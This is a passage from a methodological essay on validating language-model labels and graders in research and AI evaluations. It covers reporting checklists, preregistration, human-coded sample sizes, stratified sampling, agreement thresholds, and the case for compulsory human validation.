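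The checklist by Feuerriegel and colleagues accepts "no" as an answer and deliberately sets no validation protocol or threshold. They argue that full manual checking may be impractical in work such as literature searches, and that human "gold standards" can introduce bias. These are good reasons not to impose one rule on every use of a language model, but weaker reasons for a researcher with 50,000 labelled posts to skip validation, since people could code a random sample of 500.

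The checklist's breadth also helps explain why some items are optional. It covers studies in which people talk to a chatbot or a model simulates survey respondents, as well as studies that use model labels. Several experts told the organisers informally that they had voted against items they considered important because those items didn't apply widely enough. Two of the optional items are among the most informative for a finding that rests on model labels. The item on systematic differences is the natural place to report differential error, and a comparison with other models could show that a second model reverses the result. The note on model versions encourages authors to name every model they tested, but not to report the results from each one.

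Medicine has its own checklist, TRIPOD-LLM. According to Feuerriegel and colleagues, it covers model versions, evaluation metrics and human oversight, and clinical matters such as the patient population and the model's role in care. They considered many of its items too specific to medicine for tasks such as labelling emotions or moral language in text.

### Standards for AI evaluations

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a voluntary standard for reporting tests of whether an AI model could help someone misuse chemical or biological agents. If a model grades the answers, the developer should name it, describe its instructions and disclose whether anyone validated it. Each criterion earns 1 point, half a point or nothing. Applied to some invented statements about a grader, the scoring for validation works like this:

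| What the developer reports | Credit |
|---|---|
| **Nothing about validation** | 0 |
| **"We did not validate the grader."** | 0.5 |
| **"We did not validate the grader because we could not recruit experts in time."** | 1 |
| **"Three microbiologists with PhDs checked the grader."** | 0.5 |
| **"Three microbiologists with PhDs checked a random 10% of answers, and kappa was 0.2."** | 1 |

An unvalidated grader can receive more credit under the standard than a validated one. This makes sense as a measure of openness, and McCaslin and colleagues warn that a report can meet the standard even if the evaluation is highly flawed. It would be a mistake to rank the quality of developers' tests by total points.

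A poorly chosen agreement statistic can also hide a serious error. In one example of good reporting, three experts regrade 192 of 1,920 answers, and their grades have an average rank correlation of about 0.8 with the automated grader's. The correlation would be just as high if the grader marked every answer ten points too low. If a developer treats scores below 60% as evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability, a model that deserves 65% would score 55% and appear safe.

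Government bodies have gone further and recommended validation itself. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, advises outside evaluators to validate model graders against human judgements on a representative sample. It sets no minimum sample size or level of agreement, so a grader with a kappa of 0.2 would still count as validated. It also excludes tests of safeguards and of how models tend to behave, so it doesn't cover jailbreak tests, where the same advice would be just as useful.

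The network's guidance builds on a draft from NIST, the US standards agency. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced the draft in January 2026, presents the practices as voluntary. In February, NIST published a second report, AI 800-3, on statistics. NIST's summary of that report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, says evaluators should distinguish a model's accuracy on one fixed set of questions from its likely accuracy on similar questions, and disclose their assumptions. The summary separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question, but it doesn't mention model graders, and the choice of grader was the largest source of uncertainty in Messing's safety data.

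The European Union comes closest to having a legal requirement. Its AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them for systemic risks. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice, sets out one way to comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that regulators will presume that a company following the code complies with the Act, which gives companies a strong incentive to sign. The chapter's drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these obligations, so it does not directly affect most researchers.

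According to the network's guidance, Appendix 3 of the EU chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the result is correct under the test's own conditions. An evaluation whose grader missed half the harmful answers would presumably fail this requirement unless the developer corrected for the misses. But companies can also run "lighter-touch" evaluations throughout a model's life, which don't have to follow Appendix 3. The chapter gives the example of automated evaluations, which are the most likely to rely on a model grader.

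### Who follows the checklists

A voluntary checklist becomes binding if a journal or conference makes it a condition of publication. McCaslin and colleagues note that machine-learning conferences have widely adopted reproducibility checklists, which require authors to describe their models, data, code and procedures. The best-known example dates from NeurIPS 2019. By contrast, *How to use GUIDE-LLM* states that authors should ideally report every item and submit the completed list with their manuscript, but that full reporting is "not a prescriptive requirement".

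The same guide links to four papers with completed checklists. Each paper has at least one author who helped create GUIDE-LLM, so they provide little evidence about wider adoption. The checklist is too new to have influenced the papers in Desai, Card and Jacobs's audit, some of which reported no validation.

There is better evidence on AI developers. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared three developers' safety reports with STREAM, which they had helped to write. They chose reports that were among the most detailed available in spring 2025. The table shows the evaluation in each report that met the most criteria, counting those it met only partially:

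| | Criteria met at least partially | Criteria that applied |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI o3** | 11 | 20 |
| **Claude Opus 4** | 11 | 23 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 5 | 19 |

These reports came out before STREAM, so they show what developers disclosed without a shared standard. Practice may have improved since. Sixteen of the 23 criteria were at least partially met somewhere in the three reports, which suggests that developers could disclose much more by copying one another. None of the reports fully described how the testers had prompted the models or specified what evidence would have changed its conclusions.

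Even a small disclosure can be valuable. In its o3 report, OpenAI stated that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which models had to pick a single answer to each question. The test's designers later used a harder format in which models had to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. Because OpenAI had disclosed the format, Reed and colleagues could suggest that the easier version could not measure o3's improvement over o1.

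### Registering and reporting configurations

Readers can't tell from the final configuration how many others the researcher tried. With preregistration, a researcher files a dated plan before collecting or analysing the data, so readers can see any later departures. Feuerriegel and colleagues preregistered their Delphi study and had to disclose that adding 12 experts to the second round departed from the plan. They suggest preregistration may also be needed for research with language models, because researchers can steer results through prompts and settings.

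Preregistration makes it harder to run many configurations and keep the most convenient result, but it doesn't make the registered configuration accurate. Baumann and colleagues found a 31% risk of a wrong conclusion even for researchers who kept to one configuration.

A researcher also can't sensibly fix the wording of a prompt before seeing any outputs. The prompt in Fang and colleagues' example worked well only after several revisions. The plan can instead fix the procedure by listing the candidate models, the items for testing prompts and the rule for choosing a configuration. The researcher then freezes the chosen configuration before labelling the full collection. The international network similarly advises evaluators to tune on one set of items and report results from another.

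A preregistered plan is weaker evidence in a study that uses a language model to label existing texts than in an experiment. Someone who registers an experiment in March can't have seen data that participants will produce in April. But a model can label 50,000 existing posts in an afternoon, so a researcher could run ten configurations, look at the results and register the best one, and readers couldn't tell from the plan's date. Preregistration is more convincing when the texts haven't been written yet, such as posts about next year's election.

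The network also tells evaluators to record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why. If only one configuration out of 20 gives a significant result, readers who see all 20 will discount it. But a researcher who ran a single configuration has no discarded settings to report, even though the result may be just as fragile.

Running a planned set of configurations solves that problem, but researchers must still choose which ones to include. No list of reasonable configurations can be complete, because a prompt can be worded in endless ways and developers keep releasing models. The choice can also determine how much the results appear to agree. Suppose 18 configurations use paraphrased prompts with one model and show opposition rising, while two other models, with one prompt each, show it falling. The researcher could report that 90% of configurations show a rise, even though two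 of the three models show a fall. Adding several weak models could also make a sound result look unstable.

The share of configurations that agree is therefore not the probability that a finding is true, but reporting results from several is still useful. Three capable models from different developers, each with two prompts, would give six estimates at little cost. The researcher should choose the configurations before seeing any results and publish all six estimates. If some show a rise and others a fall, readers will know that the conclusion depends on the configuration. Even if all six agree, the researcher needs human codes, because the models could all make the same mistake.

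## How much human checking is enough

If a model's labels match the reference labels on 90 of 100 randomly chosen items, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy extends about six percentage points either side of 90%. With 400 items it extends about three points. Halving the margin takes four times as many items, but a few hundred are enough to tell good overall accuracy from poor.

Rare categories need far larger human-checked samples than common ones. If 1% of posts contain threats of violence, a random sample of 100 posts will contain no threats 37% of the time, and the researcher then can't estimate recall. Even a sample of 1,000 would contain only about ten threats. If the model found eight of ten, the 95% interval for its recall would run from about 44% to 97%.

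Agreement scores also need larger samples when a code is rare. According to ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, part of the manual for a text-coding program, a sample should be large enough for each code to produce at least five agreements by chance. If two coders each apply a code to a quarter of the items, 80 items are enough. If they each apply it to 1% of the items, they will agree on it by chance once in 10,000 items, so the sample needs 50,000.

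### A number of items, not a share of the collection

The precision of a validation sample depends almost entirely on the number of items in it, although researchers often describe its size as a percentage of the collection. *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* (2025), a study of English grammar, gives a formula for the sample size. To measure an accuracy of about 96% to within one point, a researcher needs 1,433 items from a collection of 50,000 and 1,461 from a collection of 150,000.

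In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), crowd workers labelled 1,000 election posts, about 1% of the collection, and the paper cites simulations in which 1% was sufficient. A thousand posts is a reasonable number, but 1% of a collection of 5,000 would be only 50. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) suggests having experts code 5–10% of the collection. That means 25 to 50 documents out of 500, which is probably too few, and at least 50,000 out of a million, which is far more than most studies need.

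*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) notes that no method for choosing how many human scores to collect has been widely adopted. Its own formula calculates this number from the precision the researcher wants and a pilot estimate of how well the model's scores predict human scores. If the pilot overestimates how well they do, the final estimate will be less precise than planned.

### Reading flagged and unflagged items

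To find enough rare cases, a researcher can divide the collection into groups, called strata, and draw a random sample from each at a known rate. Suppose a model flags 1,000 of 50,000 posts as threats, and people read some posts from each group:

| | Posts | Posts read | Threats found | Estimated threats in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 1,000 | 250 | 100 | 400 |
| **Not flagged** | 49,000 | 750 | 2 | 131 |

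Each flagged post that people read represents four flagged posts, and each unflagged one represents about 65 unflagged posts. Estimated recall is therefore 400 / 531, or 75%. Without the weights, it would be 100 / 102, or 98%. The weighted estimate is very uncertain because it depends on two misses. The 95% interval for the number of missed threats runs from about 16 to 470, so recall could be from 46% to 96%.

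Reading only the flagged posts would have given a precision of 40% and no information about misses. Farahat describes an earlier study of San Diego job postings in which researchers drew 1,000 postings at random and read only the 26 that a classifier had flagged as remote. Nine of those weren't remote. The researchers didn't read the other 974, so they couldn't tell how many remote jobs the classifier had missed.

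Neyman allocation, a standard rule for dividing the work, gives each group a share of the reading proportional to its size times the standard deviation of the model's errors in it. In the example, that is 1,000 × 0.49 for the flagged posts and 49,000 × 0.052 for the others, so about 84% of the reading should go to unflagged posts. Most of these will be correctly labelled, but there are so many that a small error rate changes the total considerably.

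The researcher doesn't know the error rates in advance, so Farahat recommends a pilot of 150 to 300 items followed by a second round of reading. If readers find no errors in a group during the pilot, the allocation rule would assign that group no further reading, even though its error rate may be low rather than zero. For such groups, Farahat uses the "rule of three": if people find no errors in n items, the error rate is probably below 3/n. In the remote-pay study, people read 336 unflagged postings without any remote-work keyword and found no remote jobs. The rate is therefore probably below 0.9%, which still allows for up to about 250 remote jobs among the 28,500 such postings.

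A study should also sample separately from each group it compares, with enough items per group to measure that group's error rates. The grammar study spread its sample of about 1,450 items across about 85 combinations of decade and genre. This makes the sample resemble the collection, but each combination gets 17 items on average, too few to show whether accuracy changed over time within a genre.

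Accuracy on a deliberately unbalanced sample can differ from accuracy on the whole collection. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) used a model to look for psychological risk factors in chatbot answers and oversampled rare cases for human labeling. The model matched 92.4% of the 2,959 human labels, but the paper warns that this figure describes only the targeted sample.

### Keeping the check independent

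Coders shouldn't see the model's label, because people tend to accept it. For *From Pre-labeling to Production* (2025), human experts coded identical copies of 200 records with the model's labels hidden. The two researchers who checked the labels for *LLM Use for Mental Health* (2025) instead approved or rejected each one, and the paper reports alphas from 0.91 to 1.00. Those figures measure how readily the two accepted the labels, so they aren't comparable with alphas from independent coding.

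Krippendorff explains in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti* that when coders settle doubts by consensus, agreement also looks higher than the written instructions alone would produce. Coders can still discuss difficult items, but only after the researcher has recorded their independent labels.

Coders also shouldn't see the outcome, such as a job's salary, because it can sway how they read an ambiguous item. To hide salaries, Farahat first deleted every sentence that mentioned pay, but in 6–12% of postings this also removed the words that showed the job was remote. Removing only the amounts solved the problem.

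Researchers can't validate a prompt on the same items they used to tune it. Suppose a researcher tries 20 prompts on 100 items, and each prompt has a true accuracy of 85%. If the prompts' errors are unrelated, the best will score about 92% by luck, though this inflation is smaller if the prompts make similar mistakes. Near-duplicates on both sides of a split can cause the same problem, so *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* kept all the answers generated from one test case on the same side. If a researcher rewrites the prompt after a disappointing validation result, the old validation items become tuning items, and the new prompt needs a fresh sample.

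### Where the 0.8 threshold comes from

Many researchers accept labels if kappa or alpha is above 0.8. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) describes where such thresholds come from. In 1977, Landis and Koch called kappas from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and higher ones "almost perfect". In 2004, Krippendorff treated an alpha of at least 0.8 as reliable and one between 0.667 and 0.8 as good enough only for tentative conclusions, and later suggested that 0.9 would be better. The review calls these thresholds arbitrary and without theoretical foundation. *krippendorffsalpha* (2021), a guide to a program that calculates alpha, notes that Krippendorff and others accept that the right threshold may depend on context.

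Whether labels pass can also depend on the choice of statistic. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), the human annotators answered "yes" to one of the questions in 11.8% of cases. Their kappa was 0.411, but their Gwet's AC1 was 0.846. Both measures correct for chance agreement, but AC1 depends less on how common each answer is. A journal that required 0.8 would accept these labels if the researchers reported AC1 and reject them if they reported kappa.

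Neither statistic shows whether the labels are good enough for a particular finding, because that depends on the size of the effect and on whether the errors differ between groups. Suppose two models label whether speeches attack an opponent, and 20% of party B's speeches do. The first model has 80% recall and 90% specificity for both parties, so its kappa is about 0.65 when 20% of speeches are attacks. The second has 90% recall for both parties, but its specificity is 98% for party A and 94% for party B. Its kappa is about 0.84.

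| True gap, party A minus party B | First model (kappa 0.65) | Second model (kappa 0.84) |
|---|---|---|
| **20 points** | 14.0 | 14.4 |
| **2 points** | 1.4 | −1.4 |

Either model is accurate enough to show that a 20-point gap exists. But the model that passes the 0.8 threshold gets the direction of the two-point gap wrong, while the model that fails the threshold gets it right.

A researcher can calculate in advance how much error is tolerable. With error rates like the second model's, a difference in specificity between parties of slightly more than two points would erase a two-point gap. Measuring that difference to within two points takes about 920 coded speeches per party. A 20-point gap would keep its direction even if specificity differed by ten points, so a much smaller sample would be enough. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* also rejects a uniform agreement threshold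 and directs human reviewers to the groups of items where they are most needed.

### Two proposed protocols

In their protocol for research on business strategy, Camuffo and colleagues argue that minor design choices can shift labels by 12 to 85 percentage points. In most of their tests, a model repeatedly judged which of two clothing businesses was more likely to succeed. The 85-point shift came from telling the model to answer as an environmental activist instead of as the founder. This is not a minor choice, because it changes whose opinion the researcher is measuring.

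Moving a clause within the question shifted the answers by 8 to 28 points, and naming Elon Musk or Peter Thiel as a backer, instead of someone unknown, shifted them by 12 to 13 points. All these shifts come from a single pair of descriptions, which may have been unusually close. They show that labels for one item can be unstable, but they don't show how much the average over thousands of items would change.

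For a single label, Camuffo and colleagues recommend three to five prompt wordings, each run 20 times on each of two models from different families. That comes to at least 120 labels per item, or six million for 50,000 posts. The repeated runs are probably the least useful, since random variation between runs had almost no effect on the average in Messing's safety data. If agreement between prompts or models falls below a kappa of 0.4, people should review the labels or the researcher should revise the design.

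The protocol requires a human-coded sample and a correction for studies that test a hypothesis, but it makes human validation optional for descriptive studies, which need only consistency checks. This is too lenient, because a descriptive figure can be wrong even when the labels are consistent.

To detect changes between model versions, Camuffo and colleagues suggest relabelling a fixed set of items and investigating any change in kappa of 0.05 or more. They say 30 to 50 items can be enough for yes/no labels. With the error rates from the congestion-charge example, a single changed label among 50 would shift kappa by about 0.04 to 0.07, so one borderline post could prompt an investigation.

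They also list five situations in which researchers should avoid model labels or treat them only as advice:

- decisions about individuals with serious consequences, such as hiring or diagnosis
- culturally sensitive labels that depend on human judgement
- specialised or proprietary material that the model can't have learned about
- contested concepts on which experts disagree for good reasons
- tasks where errors would cost more than the model saves

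Excluding contested concepts would rule out much research on ideology and harm. Researchers could instead keep each coder's label and compare the model with each group of coders separately. Fewer kinds of specialised material now need to be excluded too, as GPT-6 Astra's results on unpublished physics problems illustrate.

Pangakis and Wolken propose a simpler workflow that makes human validation part of every task:

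1. Write a codebook that defines the categories.
2. Have people and the model label the same 250 or so texts using that codebook.
3. Study the model's errors on those texts and revise the prompt.
4. Measure the final prompt's performance on about 1,000 other human-labelled texts, and decide whether it is good enough.

If the revisions change the meaning of a category, people may need to relabel the original texts. In Pangakis and Wolken's own tests with GPT-4, revising the prompt usually improved results only modestly, so the last step has to allow researchers to conclude that the model isn't good enough. They set no pass mark, so researchers can consider the size of the effect. The main weakness is the fixed number of texts. A thousand is plenty for a category that covers a quarter of the texts, but for one that covers 1%, the researcher would also need to sample by stratum.

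### The argument for compulsory human validation

Pangakis and Wolken write that automated annotation "*must* remain grounded in human judgment". The argument for making validation compulsory has five premises:

1. Whether a finding is right depends on how many labels are wrong and whether the errors differ between the groups being compared.
2. Error rates vary too much between tasks, texts and configurations for one study's results to establish another's.
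3. The model's output doesn't reveal its error rates.
4. People who apply the codebook to a sample can estimate those rates well enough.
5. Publishing a wrong finding would cost more than coding the sample.

If all five hold, nobody should publish a finding that rests on model labels without a human-coded sample from the same material.

The first premise follows from arithmetic. Pangakis and Wolken's evidence for the second comes from GPT-4, but Marston and colleagues showed in their study of refugee statements that newer models vary too.

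A model's output contains some clues about which labels are likely to be wrong. Pangakis and Wolken had GPT-4 label each text at least five times. It gave the same label every time for about 85% of the texts, and those labels were more accurate than the rest. Repeating the labelling can therefore help a researcher choose which texts people should read first, but it doesn't measure the error rate, since a model can make the same mistake every time.

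The fourth premise is the easiest to dispute and is narrower than the argument requires. Törnberg checked labels against senators' actual party membership, and Farahat had a field that employers had filled in. The argument supports checking against a trustworthy reference that doesn't depend on the model, and for most concepts that reference comes from people. The fifth premise is a value judgement. It doesn't apply if a researcher uses labels only to find interesting posts to read, because a mistake then wastes a few minutes.

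### Objections to compulsory validation

Some researchers argue that current models are already better than the coders most projects can afford, so checking against those coders adds errors. This can be true when a coder makes more mistakes than the model and their errors are unrelated. For yes/no labels, the coder will then be wrong in most cases where the two disagree, so replacing the model's labels with the coder's would make the data less accurate.

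A model that is more accurate than human coders on average can still make more errors on one group's texts than on another's. The coders' lower accuracy is a reason to use better reference labels, for example by having a specialist review a random sample of both the cases where the model and coder agree and those where they disagree. Even a mediocre coder can reveal a difference in the model's error rates between groups, provided the coder's mistakes are equally common in each group. If the model is wrong on 2% of one party's speeches and 10% of the other's, a coder who errs on 10% of both will disagree with it on about 12% and 18%.

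Using several models instead of people is cheaper, but the models can agree perfectly and still all make the same mistakes. Low agreement can also mislead. Camuffo and colleagues report an average kappa of 0.026 among six models, but each model had judged the same pair of businesses 20 times. With only one item, there is no meaningful way to pair one model's repeated answers with another's, so kappa should be near zero whichever business each model favors. How often each model chose each business is more informative. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the first every time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the second 85% of the time.

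The objection that human checking takes too much time is weakest for large collections. At a minute per post, two people can each code the same 500 posts in about 17 hours between them, whether the collection has 50,000 posts or a million. Coding all 50,000 twice would take nearly 1,700 hours. Farahat estimates that measuring the effect of remote work on the pay of remote jobs with a standard error of 0.05 log points requires about 550 human-checked postings with the better of two labels and 750 to 1,100 with the weaker one. A standard error of 0.03 requires about 1,500 with the better label and 2,100 to 3,000 with the weaker one. None of these numbers depends on how many postings the model labels.

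A model can also do some of the reading. In Farahat's design, a person reads every posting that a second model flags as remote or ambiguous, and a random sample of the rest. The person overturned none of the 38 decisions that mattered in that sample. By the rule of three, though, up to about 8% of such decisions could still be wrong.

If a collection has only 600 documents, people might as well code all of them. With a few thousand documents, the human labels may be more useful for training a small classifier. Pangakis and Wolken found that classifiers trained on 1,000 human labels did better than GPT-4 on 10 of 14 tasks, but GPT-4 did better on 18 of 27 tasks when the classifiers had only 250 labels. Newer language models would probably beat the classifiers more often. Rare categories require a lot of human labeling at any scale, and a researcher who can't label enough documents to measure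 recall can still report precision and an upper limit on the number of misses.

Sometimes nobody qualified is available to label the items. Pangakis and Wolken respond that if people can't produce validation labels, we may doubt whether a model can do the task either. But suitable experts may exist and be too few or too expensive, and models now solve some problems that few people can check. A small expert sample is still worth having, even if it gives only a wide interval. The researcher can also write test items whose correct labels follow from the codebook, which would expose some errors but wouldn't measure how common they are in the real collection.

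Without reference labels, a researcher can still calculate how bad the errors would have to be to overturn the finding. Suppose the share of posts that a model labels as opposing a road charge rises from 24% to 31%. If true opposition stayed at 20% and recall at 80%, a fall in specificity from 90% to about 81% would produce the whole rise. Readers can then judge whether such a fall is plausible, for instance because people began complaining about the cameras that enforce the charge and the model mistook this for opposition to the charge itself. Until someone checks the labels, the researcher has shown only that the model labelled more posts as opposed.
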